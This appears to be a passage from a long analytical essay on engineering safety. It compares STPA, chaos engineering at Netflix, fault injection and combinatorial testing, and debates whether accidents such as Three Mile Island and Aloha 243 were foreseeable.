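STPA starts from a system's few hazardous states instead of the many routes into them. Suppose the tank's owner fits a thermal fuse near the top, which melts at 95 degrees and permanently cuts the heater's power. It works whether the water overheated because of welded contacts, a misplaced sensor or a technician who bypassed the thermostat. She doesn't have to list those routes, but she still has to ask what could stop the fuse from working, such as an impatient technician replacing it with a piece of wire.

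Dulac and colleagues write that analysts usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system but can prevent whole classes of accident. That answers Perrow wherever analysts can find a control that works regardless of the route to the accident. The analysis is still incomplete in the way the Lewis committee described, because analysts can't prove they have thought of everything that might defeat the fuse. But they are looking for threats to one control instead of sorting through a billion combinations of failures.

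The diagram is a weak point because its arrows represent commands and feedback, and the jolt that shook the sensors was neither. Unless somebody knew about the jolt and added it, an analyst could draw the lander's control structure correctly and find no connection between unfolding the legs and stopping the engines. An analyst could also miss the connection between the cargo and engine room of Perrow's tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, and a diagram based on the Fermi reactor's blueprints would have omitted its zirconium sheets.

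A constraint can also be wrong. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers were told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. One day, when catalyst had just gone in and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Freezing the controls must have seemed cautious, and in most conditions it probably was. An analyst using STPA should catch this case by asking when failing to increase the cooling water is dangerous, but only if she questions the instruction instead of treating it as a constraint to enforce.

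### When slack costs too much

Some systems are hard to decouple. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that engineers don't make everything simple and loosely coupled because such designs are often less efficient and may not do what people need. Physics can also prevent decoupling. The lander's engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, however conservative the rest of the craft was. A different way of landing might have allowed more time, but it would have required a different spacecraft with its own hazards.

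Engineers cannot settle how much efficiency to give up for safety, because the question involves moral and political judgement as well as facts. Dulac and colleagues call such questions "trans-scientific", a term they take from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. This brings Leveson's side closer to Perrow than its criticisms suggest. Perrow thought the public should reject a few technologies, whereas Leveson's side insists that better designs can improve the trade-off between safety and efficiency.

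In *Safety-III*, which cites work from 2024, Leveson keeps the same position and applies it to hospitals. She argues that hazards come from inadequate control, that no accident has a single root cause, and that designers should make the whole system, including its managers and incentives, tolerate variation in how people work. She puts little weight on calculating probabilities. She also criticises the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who advises organisations to study what goes right, because a good record shows only that people's methods were safe in the conditions they have met so far and tends to make them overconfident.

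That warning also applies to her own evidence. She credits the systems approach with large falls in accident rates, especially in aviation. But she also says that parts of it have been in use for 70 years, and that conventional safety engineering, which analyses chains of failures, was standard throughout. We therefore can't tell from aviation's record how much of the improvement came from STPA and how much from better engines, better training and older methods. To find out, somebody would have to give the same design to teams using different methods before anyone knew its faults, and then see which teams found them.

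## Chaos engineering and fault injection: finding interactions by experiment

A properly wired leg test might have saved the Mars Polar Lander, even if nobody had suspected a false signal. Some engineers use tests like this as their main defence against hidden interactions. They argue that if nobody can work out on paper how a system's parts will affect one another, somebody should disturb the system on purpose and see what happens.

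### From railway signals to Chaos Monkey

Fault injection means causing faults deliberately to see how a system responds. Hardware engineers were doing it long before chaos engineering. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, put physical faults into prototypes to test whether the mechanisms meant to detect faults and work around them did so. One prototype was part of a computerised railway interlocking, the equipment that stops signals from sending two trains onto the same track.

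Fault injection tests can measure coverage, the share of faults that a protective mechanism handles successfully. Suppose a controller develops one fault a year, and a spare takes over whenever the mechanism catches it. A fault would get through about once every 100 years at 99% coverage, and about once every 10 years at 90%. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) combines coverage measurements with the rate at which faults occur to estimate a whole system's dependability. A report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses fault injection on a digital control system for the same purpose, but lists unknown failure modes among the unsolved problems.

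Nobody could fully describe Netflix's system. The company's apps depend on hundreds of small programs, called services, which call one another over a network and belong to different teams. In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) quote the computer scientist Jim Gray's old advice to install proven equipment and then leave it alone. Netflix couldn't do this because its engineers changed the live system hundreds of times a day, so a hazard analysis would have been out of date within hours.

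Netflix's engineers began with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers can respond. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025) dates Netflix's first public description of it to 2011. The engineers came to design every service to survive the loss of a server. *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix* (Hochstein, 2018) describes Latency Monkey, which slowed services down, as "too dangerous". A later tool, Failure Injection Testing, let engineers choose which calls between services should fail, and for which customers. Once a month, in an exercise called Chaos Kong, they also simulated the loss of one of the three regions where Netflix ran its servers by moving customers out of it.

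### The procedure

Chaos engineering turns this sort of disruption into controlled experiments, usually on the live system. With one of Netflix's own examples, the procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a measure that shows whether the system is working for its users, and learn its steady state, meaning how it normally behaves. Netflix counts how many people press play each second and get a video. The count rises and falls over the day, but in much the same way every week.
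2. State a hypothesis, usually that the measure won't change. Netflix has a bookmarks service that remembers where each viewer stopped. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, only from the beginning.
3. Pick two small groups of users at random, say 1% each.
4. Inject a realistic fault for one group only, for example by making every call to the bookmarks service return an error.
5. Compare the two groups. If the measure differs, the experiment has found a weakness. If it doesn't, the engineers have a little more reason to trust the system.
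6. Stop early if the fault is hurting people.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that does most of this automatically. For each experiment it builds two new sets of servers, one per group, with the same software and settings. If the service under test normally runs on 180 servers, each set gets two. The engineers compare the new sets with each other, so a difference can't be due to their small size. The platform counts successful starts every second, because Netflix's main monitoring system runs about five minutes behind. It runs experiments only from nine to five on weekdays, affects at most 5% of the traffic in any region, and runs no experiments while engineers are moving customers out of a region in trouble.

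The size of the groups is a compromise. Hochstein points out that injecting too much hurts customers needlessly, while injecting too little can't show whether there is a weakness. To take invented figures, if each group would normally start 1,000 videos, chance alone typically makes the two counts differ by about

√(1,000 + 1,000) ≈ 45

If a fault stops 2% of viewers from starting a video, a group with 1,000 expected starts loses only 20, which nobody would notice. With 100,000 expected starts in each group, the fault prevents 2,000, well above the difference of about 450 expected by chance.

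### A slow recommendation service

An online shop's checkout page might also suggest a few products, which it gets from a separate recommendation service. Each checkout server has five threads. A thread handles one order at a time and can't start another while it waits for the suggestions. A server receives ten orders a second, and each takes 100 milliseconds of work plus the wait. If the recommendation service returns an error or doesn't answer within one second (the timeout), the page appears without suggestions (the fallback).

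The number of threads a server needs is the number of orders per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes.

| Recommendation service | Time per order | Threads needed | Orders completed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (answers in 50 ms) | 150 ms | 1.5 | 10 |
| Down (error at once) | 100 ms | 1 | 10 |
| Slow (answers in 900 ms) | 1,000 ms | 10 | 5 |

If the recommendation service stops completely, the failure is harmless and even makes checkout a little faster. But if the service slows down and answers just inside the timeout, the fallback never starts, the threads run out, and half the customers can't pay. An analyst doing an FMEA might well correctly write "service stops: customers see no suggestions" and never consider the slow case.

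The shop takes 1,000 orders a second on 100 servers. Its engineers send 1% of customers to a new control server and another 1% to an experimental one. They first make the experimental server's calls for suggestions fail, and both servers still complete ten orders a second. Then they add 850 milliseconds to every call instead. After 30 seconds the control server has completed about 300 orders and the experimental one about 150, a gap far bigger than chance would produce, so they stop the experiment. About 150 customers have to try again. If the recommendation service had slowed down like this on its own for ten minutes, 300,000 orders would have failed. The engineers cut the timeout to 200 milliseconds, so that an order takes at most 300 milliseconds and a server needs three threads.

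Netflix engineers found a fault by adding about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call, which made the waiting calls use up all the threads reserved for them. Customers got a fallback rather than an error, but the timeout was much longer than the service normally needed, and the remedy was to shorten it. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes a fallback that makes an overload worse, much as Perrow would expect of a safety device. Service A normally calls B, which calls C. When C is overloaded, B starts returning errors, and A's fallback is to call C directly, which adds to the overload.

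An analyst with a calculator could have found the shop's fault, and probably Netflix's too. The Netflix team gathered every service's timeouts so that they could generate experiments automatically, and they spotted some mismatches without running any. The information was already available, but nobody had put it together. Some of the benefit that people credit to chaos engineering may come from collecting this information rather than from the experiments.

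O'Reilly's *Chaos engineering*, a book by Netflix engineers, describes a hypothetical case based on real events. A customer's phone loses its signal and queues up several hundred requests, which all reach the one server that handles that customer when the signal returns. To cope, the server starts sending stored copies of old answers, which takes little work. A program that saves money by removing idle servers detects the low load and shuts this one down. Its neighbours take over its requests and switch to stored copies too. Customers notice a poorer page and reload it, which adds more requests, and the group of servers shrinks until it collapses.

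Every part behaved sensibly, as on the Mars Polar Lander. The book's claim that the interaction is too complex for any human to predict seems too strong. An analyst using STPA would ask when the command to remove a server is dangerous, and one possible answer is "when the server's load is low because it has stopped doing its real job". But she would have to ask this about every automatic command in a system that changes daily, and a burst of requests from a few phones would test the interaction with less effort.

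### Working backwards from a good outcome

Even a company that can run experiments continuously has to choose which ones to run. Injecting faults at random rarely produces a particular combination, and asking the engineers who know each service takes their time and depends on their hunches. In *Lineage-driven Fault Injection*, Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein (2015) proposed starting from a successful outcome, identifying the services that made it possible, and working out which faults would have prevented it.

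Suppose a customer opens an app and gets a list of films from a cache, a store of ready-made answers. The obvious experiment is to make the cache fail. The customer gets a list anyway, because a fallback builds one from scratch, using a list-maker, a profile service and a catalogue service. So the engineers now know of two routes:

list = cache OR (list-maker AND profiles AND catalogue)

According to this formula, the customer gets no list only if the cache fails and at least one of the other three services fails too. That leaves three pairs to try: the cache with the list-maker, with profiles, or with the catalogue. If disabling a pair stops the list from arriving, the engineers have found a weakness and can postpone testing larger combinations that contain that pair. If the list still arrives, there must be another fallback, which they add to the formula. The four services can fail in 15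 combinations, but four experiments are enough unless more fallbacks turn up.

The first version, Molly, ran on simulations of programs written in a special language. It found critical bugs in seven of 14 fault-tolerant systems and could guarantee that the other seven had none, up to a limit on the length of the run and for the kinds of fault it considered. One program with a bug was a well-known method for broadcasting a message to a group of computers. The method is provably correct if computers can crash but messages always arrive. The programmer was using it where messages could be lost, and it failed when Molly dropped one.

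Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, adapted the idea to Netflix's live system. They tested the request that loads the app when a customer opens it, which touches dozens of services and has hundreds of points where something can fail. Testing every combination would have taken roughly 2¹⁰⁰ experiments, but the method covered the space in just under 200. It found 11 new faults that could stop customers streaming, several of which required a combination of failures.

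The team couldn't replay a request, because the live system changes from one moment to the next. Instead, they treated all requests that use the same set of services as the same request, and trained a classifier to predict which incoming requests these would be. This could miss a weakness that depends on the order of the calls or on something the customer did earlier. Some injected faults also disabled the mechanism that reported errors, so the team counted missing data as a failure. The results were preliminary, and most of the people reporting them worked at Netflix. Still, Netflix had been breaking its own system on purpose for about five years by then, and it is impressive that 200 well-chosen experiments found so much more. An enormous number of combinations is much less of an obstacle to testing when most of them provably can't matter.

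### Faults that nobody listed

Engineers can inject only faults that somebody has thought of. If nobody can list everything that might go wrong, a list of faults to inject looks no better than the list of part failures in an FMEA.

Chaos engineers can reply that an ordinary fault may have consequences that aren't ordinary. Someone at the shop only had to ask what would happen if a service were slow, without foreseeing that the threads would run out. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, add that a service calling another can encounter only three kinds of failure: an error, a corrupted answer, or a delay that may never end. A failing disk, bad code and a cut cable can all look like the same delay to the caller. They conjecture that injecting only delays, at the points where one service calls another, would deal with most bugs in the code that handles faults.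 Engineers can therefore prepare for a cause they haven't identified, as with the thermal fuse on the heated tank.

Imitating a fault's symptoms doesn't always show how a system will respond to the fault itself. Netflix's tools could imitate only errors and delays. One experiment suggested that customers would be fine if a certain service returned errors. But Netflix also had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find one another. Both faults make the service unavailable, but the system evidently coped only with the first. The O'Reilly book also warns that teams are often surprised by which resources they share, and advises engineers to inject underlying causes as well as symptoms.

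*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing faults for OpenStack, open-source software for running a cloud. One tool altered the code by fixed rules, and two language models wrote their own faults. On Nova, the part of OpenStack that manages virtual machines, one of the 23 rule-based faults caused a failure in the worst category, "catastrophic", compared with six of 21 and five of 22 for the language models. The rule-based faults caused seven silent failures, which raise no error, compared with two and four for the language models. These numbers are small, and the tools altered different functions, which may account for part of the gap. On Cinder, which handles storage, none of the 56 faults was catastrophic. The choice of faults probably affects what engineers find, but so does the system, and nobody could have predicted from the list of faults alone that Cinder would hold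 up better than Nova.

*ChaosEater* (2025) uses language models for the whole chaos engineering cycle, including the choice of a steady state. Its instructions call for measures that each cover a single component, whereas Basiri and colleagues (2017) recommended measuring at the boundary of the whole system, where customers use it. A tool set up like ChaosEater may be good at finding weak components but less good at finding harmful interactions between healthy ones.

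### What an experiment on a live system needs

The method suits Netflix because a failure there is cheap. A customer in the unlucky 1% sees a duller list of films or has to press play again. A reactor or an aircraft in service is different in almost every respect that matters:

| What the method needs | Video service | Reactor or aircraft in service |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that is small and reversible | A viewer tries again | Nobody can undo a melted core or a crash |
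| A fault confined to a small share | 1% of customers | One core, or everybody on board |
| Many repetitions | Thousands of video starts in one experiment | Few machines, and dangerous states that seldom occur |
| A steady state that shows harm quickly | Successful starts per second | Power output or smooth flight, which can look normal as safety margins shrink |

Even where the conditions hold, the O'Reilly book tells engineers to inject only events that they expect the system to handle, and to fix known weaknesses first. The experiment is meant to check their belief that the system is safe. If that belief is wrong at a nuclear plant, the experiment could cause an accident, as it did at Chernobyl.

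The injection tools are also new parts that can fail. Hochstein shows an error log produced by Netflix's own fault-injection code, which sat in a library that every application shared, and remarks that safety adds complexity.

Perrow's distinction between complexity and coupling helps explain where the method works. Netflix's services interact in many hidden ways, but timeouts, fallbacks and spare regions give them slack, which makes them more like Perrow's loosely coupled university than his tightly coupled nuclear plant. The experiments check that this slack exists. A tightly coupled plant has less slack to check, and its operators have less time to stop an experiment that is going badly.

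The O'Reilly book says that large banks use chaos engineering to check the backups in their payment systems, and that the practice has spread to manufacturing and healthcare. The book promotes chaos engineering, so this is weaker evidence than published experiments would be. Even software teams may be more cautious than Netflix. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing about chaos engineering in software delivery, found plenty on steady states and hypotheses but surprisingly little on running experiments in the live system.

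Engineers who build reactors and railways inject faults into prototypes and test rigs instead, as Arlat's group did. Basiri and colleagues argue that no test copy fully reproduces a live system, so the industries where failures would do the most harm have to rely on what Netflix's engineers consider second best. A simulator can reveal a combination that nobody had worked out, but only if its programmers included the physics behind it. A prototype is subject to the physics whether or not anyone understands it, but it is usually new, so it can't reveal faults that come with age, such as the slow cracking of the tank's steel.

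## Were the accidents unforeseeable or only unforeseen?

Sailors who listen for a wrong engine setting and engineers who inject faults both assume that a coming accident leaves a trace that people could find in time. The British sociologist Barry Turner built a theory on that assumption in his studies of what he called man-made disasters, published in 1976 and 1978, shortly before Perrow wrote about Three Mile Island. Downer reports that Turner found unheeded warnings before all of these disasters, which Turner called failures of foresight because people could have averted them by acting on the warnings.

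If Turner is right, disasters are avoidable in principle, and researchers need to explain why people miss or dismiss the warnings. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan later gave one explanation, that organisations accept small departures from what they expect, one at a time, until nobody sees them as warnings any more. Turner argued, though, that in practice the problem often resists any solution. The retrospective *Barry Turner* quotes a remark that Perrow shows no sign of having known Turner's work. Perrow concluded that some accidents give no usable warning, yet several people had written warnings about his main example.

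### Who knew before Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser filled while the core was losing water, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. Nearly the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio. A faulty relief valve let water escape, and the operators cut back the pumps when they saw the pressuriser readings rise, although pressure in the core was falling. Perrow thinks they were lucky, because the plant was running at about 9% of capacity. They soon found the faulty valve and bypassed it before the core was damaged.

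Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, sent an engineer named Kelley to investigate an incident at Davis-Besse. He gave a seminar and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with the same equipment not to cut back the pumps too soon. His superior, Dunn, circulated the memo, but the only engineer who replied had misunderstood it. The training department assured them that operators were already taught not to do this, though the operators at Davis-Besse had just done it.

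A colleague named Novack then sent the memo to Karrasch in customer services, the division that dealt with anything likely to interrupt a plant's output. Karrasch said he had passed it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. Novack kept telephoning for months. Finally an engineer named Walters met Karrasch at a water cooler and asked about the memo. Karrasch hurriedly told him, in effect, that there was no problem. Walters couldn't tell whether he meant no problem with filling the pressuriser or no problem with uncovering the core, but he let the matter drop.

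Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had described the danger in a long memo he wrote while his employer was thinking of buying a similar reactor. The memo described a leak that starts the emergency pumps, pressuriser readings that rise while pressure in the core falls, and operators who cut the pumps back because they fear filling the pressuriser. The core would then overheat within minutes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received the memo in November 1977, acknowledged the problem, and told nobody else. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had considered all these matters.

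The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins thinks this history takes away the theory's best example. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, Hopkins (2001) argues that the accident was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, and that management failures readily explain it. Such explanations stress how well organisations pass on information. Hopkins (1999) had already objected, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and defines its concepts too loosely for anyone to say which ones. Without Three Mile Island, it covers even less. He also suggests that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that blaming management does this equally well. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether anyone could have foreseen the accident.

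*Safety and accident analysis* (2019), another essay on the blog Understanding Society, finds the same disagreement in Hopkins's study of an accident at the Longford gas plant in Australia. It interprets his interest in safety cases as an implicit criticism of Perrow's pessimism.

### Warnings that stand out afterwards

Most of the evidence against Perrow on this point comes from his own article, in which he describes both memos in detail and argues that they don't count as foresight.

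Perrow points out that American nuclear plants were sending the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, and that the commission had no reasonable system for analysing them. Karrasch denied to investigators that he had failed to communicate. He said the memo had a low priority because new safety standards from the commission were taking up his division's time. Perrow agrees, and says the priority was wrong only in retrospect. He also argues that sending every warning to every plant would not have helped. Some seventy plants, several manufacturers and a number of laboratories would have sent one another more messages than they could handle, and an operator would have had to remember the right one in the middle of an emergency.

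Inspectors may judge the same plant differently after an accident. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* describes a West Virginia chemical plant owned by Union Carbide, the company responsible for Bhopal. Federal safety inspectors declared it very safe. Shortly afterwards it released poisonous gas, and about 100 people needed hospital treatment. The inspectors came back, described the plant as an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company.

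Downer goes further, arguing that if a stuck valve looks like any harmless irregularity until somebody knows an accident followed, there may be no warning sign to miss. In that case, organisations aren't failing to notice warning signs in a way that sociologists could correct.

This argument works well for stuck valves but much less well for Michelson's warning. He had described how a leak would fool the operators, what they would do, and what would happen to the core, so others did not have to work out the danger from a bare fault report. Perrow writes that people cannot see the warning of an unimaginable event "because it cannot be believed", but Michelson had imagined this one, and Kelley, Dunn and Novack had seen enough to believe it.

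Perrow also attributes the delay to some of the company's experts, who shared the operators' fear of filling the pressuriser. If so, the company heard the warning rather than overlooking the memo, and its engineers disagreed about the remedy. The disagreement was reasonable, since leaving the pumps on later proved dangerous at another plant. But engineers can work on such a disagreement with calculations and tests before anything goes wrong.

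The accident looks more foreseeable from the figures than Perrow implies. This kind of relief valve had already failed at least eleven times at other plants, including Davis-Besse, and once at Three Mile Island's own second reactor. Counting the accident, that makes at least thirteen failures, one of which ruined a core. A single case can't give a reliable rate, and the true number of failures may be higher, but odds of one in thirteen, or even one in fifty, are far higher than those of the billion-to-one coincidences in Downer's argument. One engineer spending an hour on each of the 2,000 reports would need about a year to read them, but nobody at the commission had that job.

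Perrow's argument is stronger where a system has thousands of documented problems and each is serious. The space shuttle, with its thousands of waivers, was such a system, and Dulac and colleagues say that deciding which unresolved problems should come first is itself difficult. The foam problem that destroyed *Columbia* had long been known, but shuttles had kept returning safely despite it.

### Unanticipated by whom?

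Leveson and colleagues make their sharpest criticism of Perrow's categories in a note. They write that, by his definition, a component failure accident differs from a system accident only in being "anticipatable".

Their paraphrase replaces Perrow's word *unanticipated* with *unanticipatable*, and much of the dispute depends on that change. *Unanticipated* describes what certain people had thought of by a certain date, while *unanticipatable* is a claim about what people could have thought of. Perrow's definition uses the weaker word, but his conclusion that no amount of effort would have prevented the accident requires the stronger one.

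The definition also makes part of the theory true automatically. If a system accident is one that nobody anticipated, research can never find one that somebody did. Once Michelson's memo comes to light, a defender can move Three Mile Island into the other category and leave the theory intact. Downer replies to a similar complaint from Hopkins that the normal accident is an ideal type, and that disputes about particular cases don't make it useless. That is a fair defence of the idea, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to count normal accidents, because the count depends on somebody's judgement, after the event, of what people expected.

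"Unanticipated" could mean at least three things:

- **By these people.** The operators in the control room did not anticipate the accident, and nothing in their training would have led them to. This is usually easy to establish, but it is true of a great many accidents that nobody would call inevitable, including those in which the manual was in a locked drawer.
- **By any competent analyst.** No skilled person with the information then available would have worked it out. Michelson refutes this for Three Mile Island, and he did it from outside, on behalf of a customer that had not yet bought a reactor. He had not listed everything that went wrong that morning, such as the closed valves on the emergency feedwater lines, but those had no significant effect on the damage.
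- **By anyone.** No person could have predicted it by any method short of running the plant. This would be unpredictability in principle, and one correct prediction is enough to disprove it.

Three Mile Island had therefore been anticipated, but not by the people who most needed to know. A defender of Perrow might answer that organisations will keep mislaying such memos, and that a reactor that depends on them for its safety will eventually melt down. That may well be right, but it is now a theory about how organisations handle information, and it suggests different remedies, starting with an engineer to read the reports. Hopkins makes much the same objection to later versions of Perrow's theory that add organisational sociology, group interests and power, which he thinks replace the original theory rather than extend it.

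The psychologist James Reason took a position in between. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) separates latent failures from local triggers. A latent failure is a bad decision that lies dormant, often for years, until something sets it off. The design of the misleading indicator light at Three Mile Island is an example. Reason thinks that foreseeing every trigger is virtually impossible, but that people with enough access and knowledge can find latent failures beforehand. They should therefore look for faults like the misleading light rather than try to predict when a valve will stick.

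He acknowledges that the idea of latent failures would have no value if people could identify them only in retrospect, case by case. He cites an analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 that found 387 root causes, only about 8% of which began with the operators. This is weak support because the investigators found the causes after the events. Better evidence comes from a 1983 study by Kjellén, which matched safe and unsafe companies on other characteristics. A good safety information system was the second-best way to tell them apart, after the concern of top managers. The companies that collected warnings seem to have benefited from them, although safe companies may also just keep better records.

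### The roof of Aloha 243

Neither Turner nor Perrow allows for an accident that has a single cause, involves no odd interactions, and still surprises every expert. Downer thinks such accidents happen, and gives an airliner accident as his example.

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737, left Hilo, Hawaii. At 24,000 feet an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away, leaving rows of passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, fell to her death, and 65 people were injured. The pilots managed to land.

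Airliners inflate and deflate slightly on every flight, and the repeated stress slowly weakens the metal, a process called fatigue. Engineers had two reasons to think that fatigue could not tear a 737 open. The first was that cracks grew slowly, so routine inspections would find one long before it became dangerous. The second was that any tear would stay small. The designers had divided the fuselage into panels 10 inches square, bounded by tear straps, strips meant to turn a crack aside. A torn panel would flap open and let the air out gently, giving an obvious warning. The design also allowed for a tear of 40 inches across two panels, because the worst damage anyone expected was from a broken engine blade piercing the side.

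Boeing's engineers had driven two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open safely, with holes shorter than 40 inches. They inflated and deflated half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they expected a 737 to make, and found no major cracks. Later they bought and tested an old airframe, which also behaved as they had calculated.

The weak point was a row of rivets. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around many rivet holes at once, but believed that no such crack could grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections. For a single crack this was probably true. An inspector with modern equipment can find a crack of about 0.04 inches, which would have to become 1,000 times longer to reach 40 inches. But if cracks start on both sides of every hole, and the rivets are an inch apart (an invented spacing), each crack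 has to grow to only about half an inch, or some twelve times longer, before it meets its neighbour. Forty inches of metal then part almost at once, leaving no small crack for the straps to turn aside.

The tests had left out the conditions that produce such a row of cracks. The overlapping sheets of early 737s were held together partly by glue, which came on a tape that workers had to keep cold until it was in place. If the tape was too cold it gathered moisture, and if it was too warm it set early, and either way the bond was poor. The Aloha aircraft, built in 1969, made many short flights in warm sea air. Salt water got between its sheets, corroded them and forced them apart, which put extra stress on the rivets. The fuselage that Boeing inflated 150,000 times was new, well glued and dry. The old airframe also had sound glue and had never flown routes in Hawaii.

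More tests of the same sort would not have helped. Engineers can't reproduce every combination of age, weather and workmanship, so they rely on theory to choose which ones to test. Their theory was that the number of flights mattered most, so they varied that. Downer classes the accident as epistemic because people had good reasons for their false belief.

The Aloha accident was perhaps not quite unforeseeable. Downer himself reports that engineers admitted their best fatigue calculations for real aircraft were little more than informed guesses. The industry also knew that some early 737s had flaws that made their skins crack. An engineer who put the two facts together might have asked for a test on a badly glued fuselage in salt spray. The official investigators criticised Aloha's maintenance too, although the airline protested that it had followed all the rules, and few if any penalties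 followed. Still, Downer's account has no one like Michelson and no memo that describes small cracks joining up and running past the straps, and the engineers and regulators whose job was to doubt the design had accepted the belief.

Downer compares the two kinds of accident on five points:

| | Normal accidents | Epistemic accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone foresee them? | No, because there are too many possible interactions | No, because all engineering rests on beliefs that may be false |
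| Where are they most likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Will the same accident happen again? | Probably not, since it takes a rare coincidence | Probably, since the false belief applies to every copy of the design |
| Do they upset engineering theory? | Rarely, because everyone knows that valves stick | Yes |
| Do engineers learn much from them? | Little, except that such systems have accidents | A great deal |

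The row on repetition fits the history of aviation. In 1954 a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up and fell into the sea, and investigators couldn't work out why. Four months later another broke up from the same cause, and engineers then discovered that the corners of the square windows concentrated the stress. Downer thinks that if the Aloha aircraft had been lost over the ocean, others would surely have followed. In the row on innovation, he disagrees with Perrow, who lists exotic new materials among the things that make modern aircraft safer. Downer points out that a panel made of a new composite is neither complex nor tightly coupled, and is risky only because nobody has decades of experience with it.

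Three Mile Island also does badly on this test. Downer says that its exact mixture of valves, lights and tags might never occur again, which is surely true, but almost any accident is unique when described in that much detail. The events that led to the core damage (a leaking relief valve, a misleading pressuriser and operators cutting back the pumps) had already occurred at Davis-Besse. Engineers also learned useful lessons from the accident. The company changed its instructions and altered the design so that the reactor relied less on the valve. By Downer's own criteria, his standard example of a normal accident has at least two features of the other kind.

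### Evidence that would tell them apart

Arguments from single cases can continue indefinitely, because each side can choose its cases. It would be more useful to count how many accidents had a specific warning beforehand and how many equally specific warnings were not followed by an accident.

For this purpose a specific warning would have to name the equipment, the sequence of events and the harm, in a document written before the accident. Michelson's memo qualifies. A complaint that a plant is badly run does not, nor does anything that an inspector says afterwards. The possible results point in different directions:

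| What the records from before the accident contain | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A specific warning, and few like it that came to nothing | A failure of foresight, as Turner thought |
| A specific warning, among hundreds like it that came to nothing | Somebody foresaw it, but nobody could have known which warning to heed |
| No specific warning, and the accident overturned an engineering belief | An epistemic accident |
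| No specific warning, and no belief overturned | A system accident in Perrow's strict sense |

Three Mile Island seems to belong in the first row, though nobody can be sure without knowing how many other memos as good as Michelson's were in the commission's files. Aloha 243 looks like the third. Of the accidents Perrow describes, the one involving the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* may come closest to the fourth, since it is hard to imagine anyone warning in advance about that route from a sunken wreck to the engine room.

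The second row is a matter of degree, and it depends on money as much as on knowledge. Suppose a hundred warnings as specific as Michelson's were in circulation, and one preceded an accident with a billion-dollar clean-up, roughly what Three Mile Island cost. Spending up to ten million dollars on each of the hundred would have been worthwhile, even without counting harm to people. Kelley had asked for a letter to the plants that used the equipment. Perrow is right that operators can't memorise hundreds of letters, but they would not have needed to if the company had fitted an indicator that showed the valve's actual position.

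Counting the warnings that came to nothing is much harder, because investigators study places where accidents have happened. Perrow complains that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, and that nobody visits the plants that had both and ran without trouble. Researchers could avoid this by choosing plants before anything goes wrong there, collecting every written warning, asking engineers who don't know the outcomes to rate how specific and serious each one is, and then waiting to see what happens. For accidents as rare as core melts, the wait would be far too long, so they would have to use smaller events, such as the relief-valve failures that plants were already reporting, and hope that the large accidents resemble them.

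## How many conditions must coincide to cause a failure?

Three conditions nearly explain the damage at Three Mile Island: a stuck valve, a misleading light and a rule against filling the pressuriser. An analyst who wanted to find every dangerous trio in a plant with 1,000 parts would have a long list to work through:

Pairs: 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

Triples: 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000

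Among 1,000 conditions there are about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 41 billion groups of four. At one second each, checking the pairs would take six days, the triples five years and the groups of four 1,300 years. These numbers seem to support Perrow's view that the possible combinations are nearly limitless. They matter less if one test can check many combinations at once, and if few failures need more than three or four conditions. Software engineers have evidence on both points.

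### Thirteen tests instead of 1,024

Suppose a device has three on/off switches, and some pair of settings makes it crash. Testing everything takes eight tests, but these four are enough:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of settings. Engineers call a table like this a covering array. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the larger example of a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and underline, that a user can switch on or off. The ten effects can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. They also form 120 triples, each with eight possible settings, which makes 960 three-way settings to check. Each test checks 120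 of them, so eight tests would be enough if no two tests checked the same one. Some overlap is unavoidable, and the manual's array covers all 960 in 13 tests.

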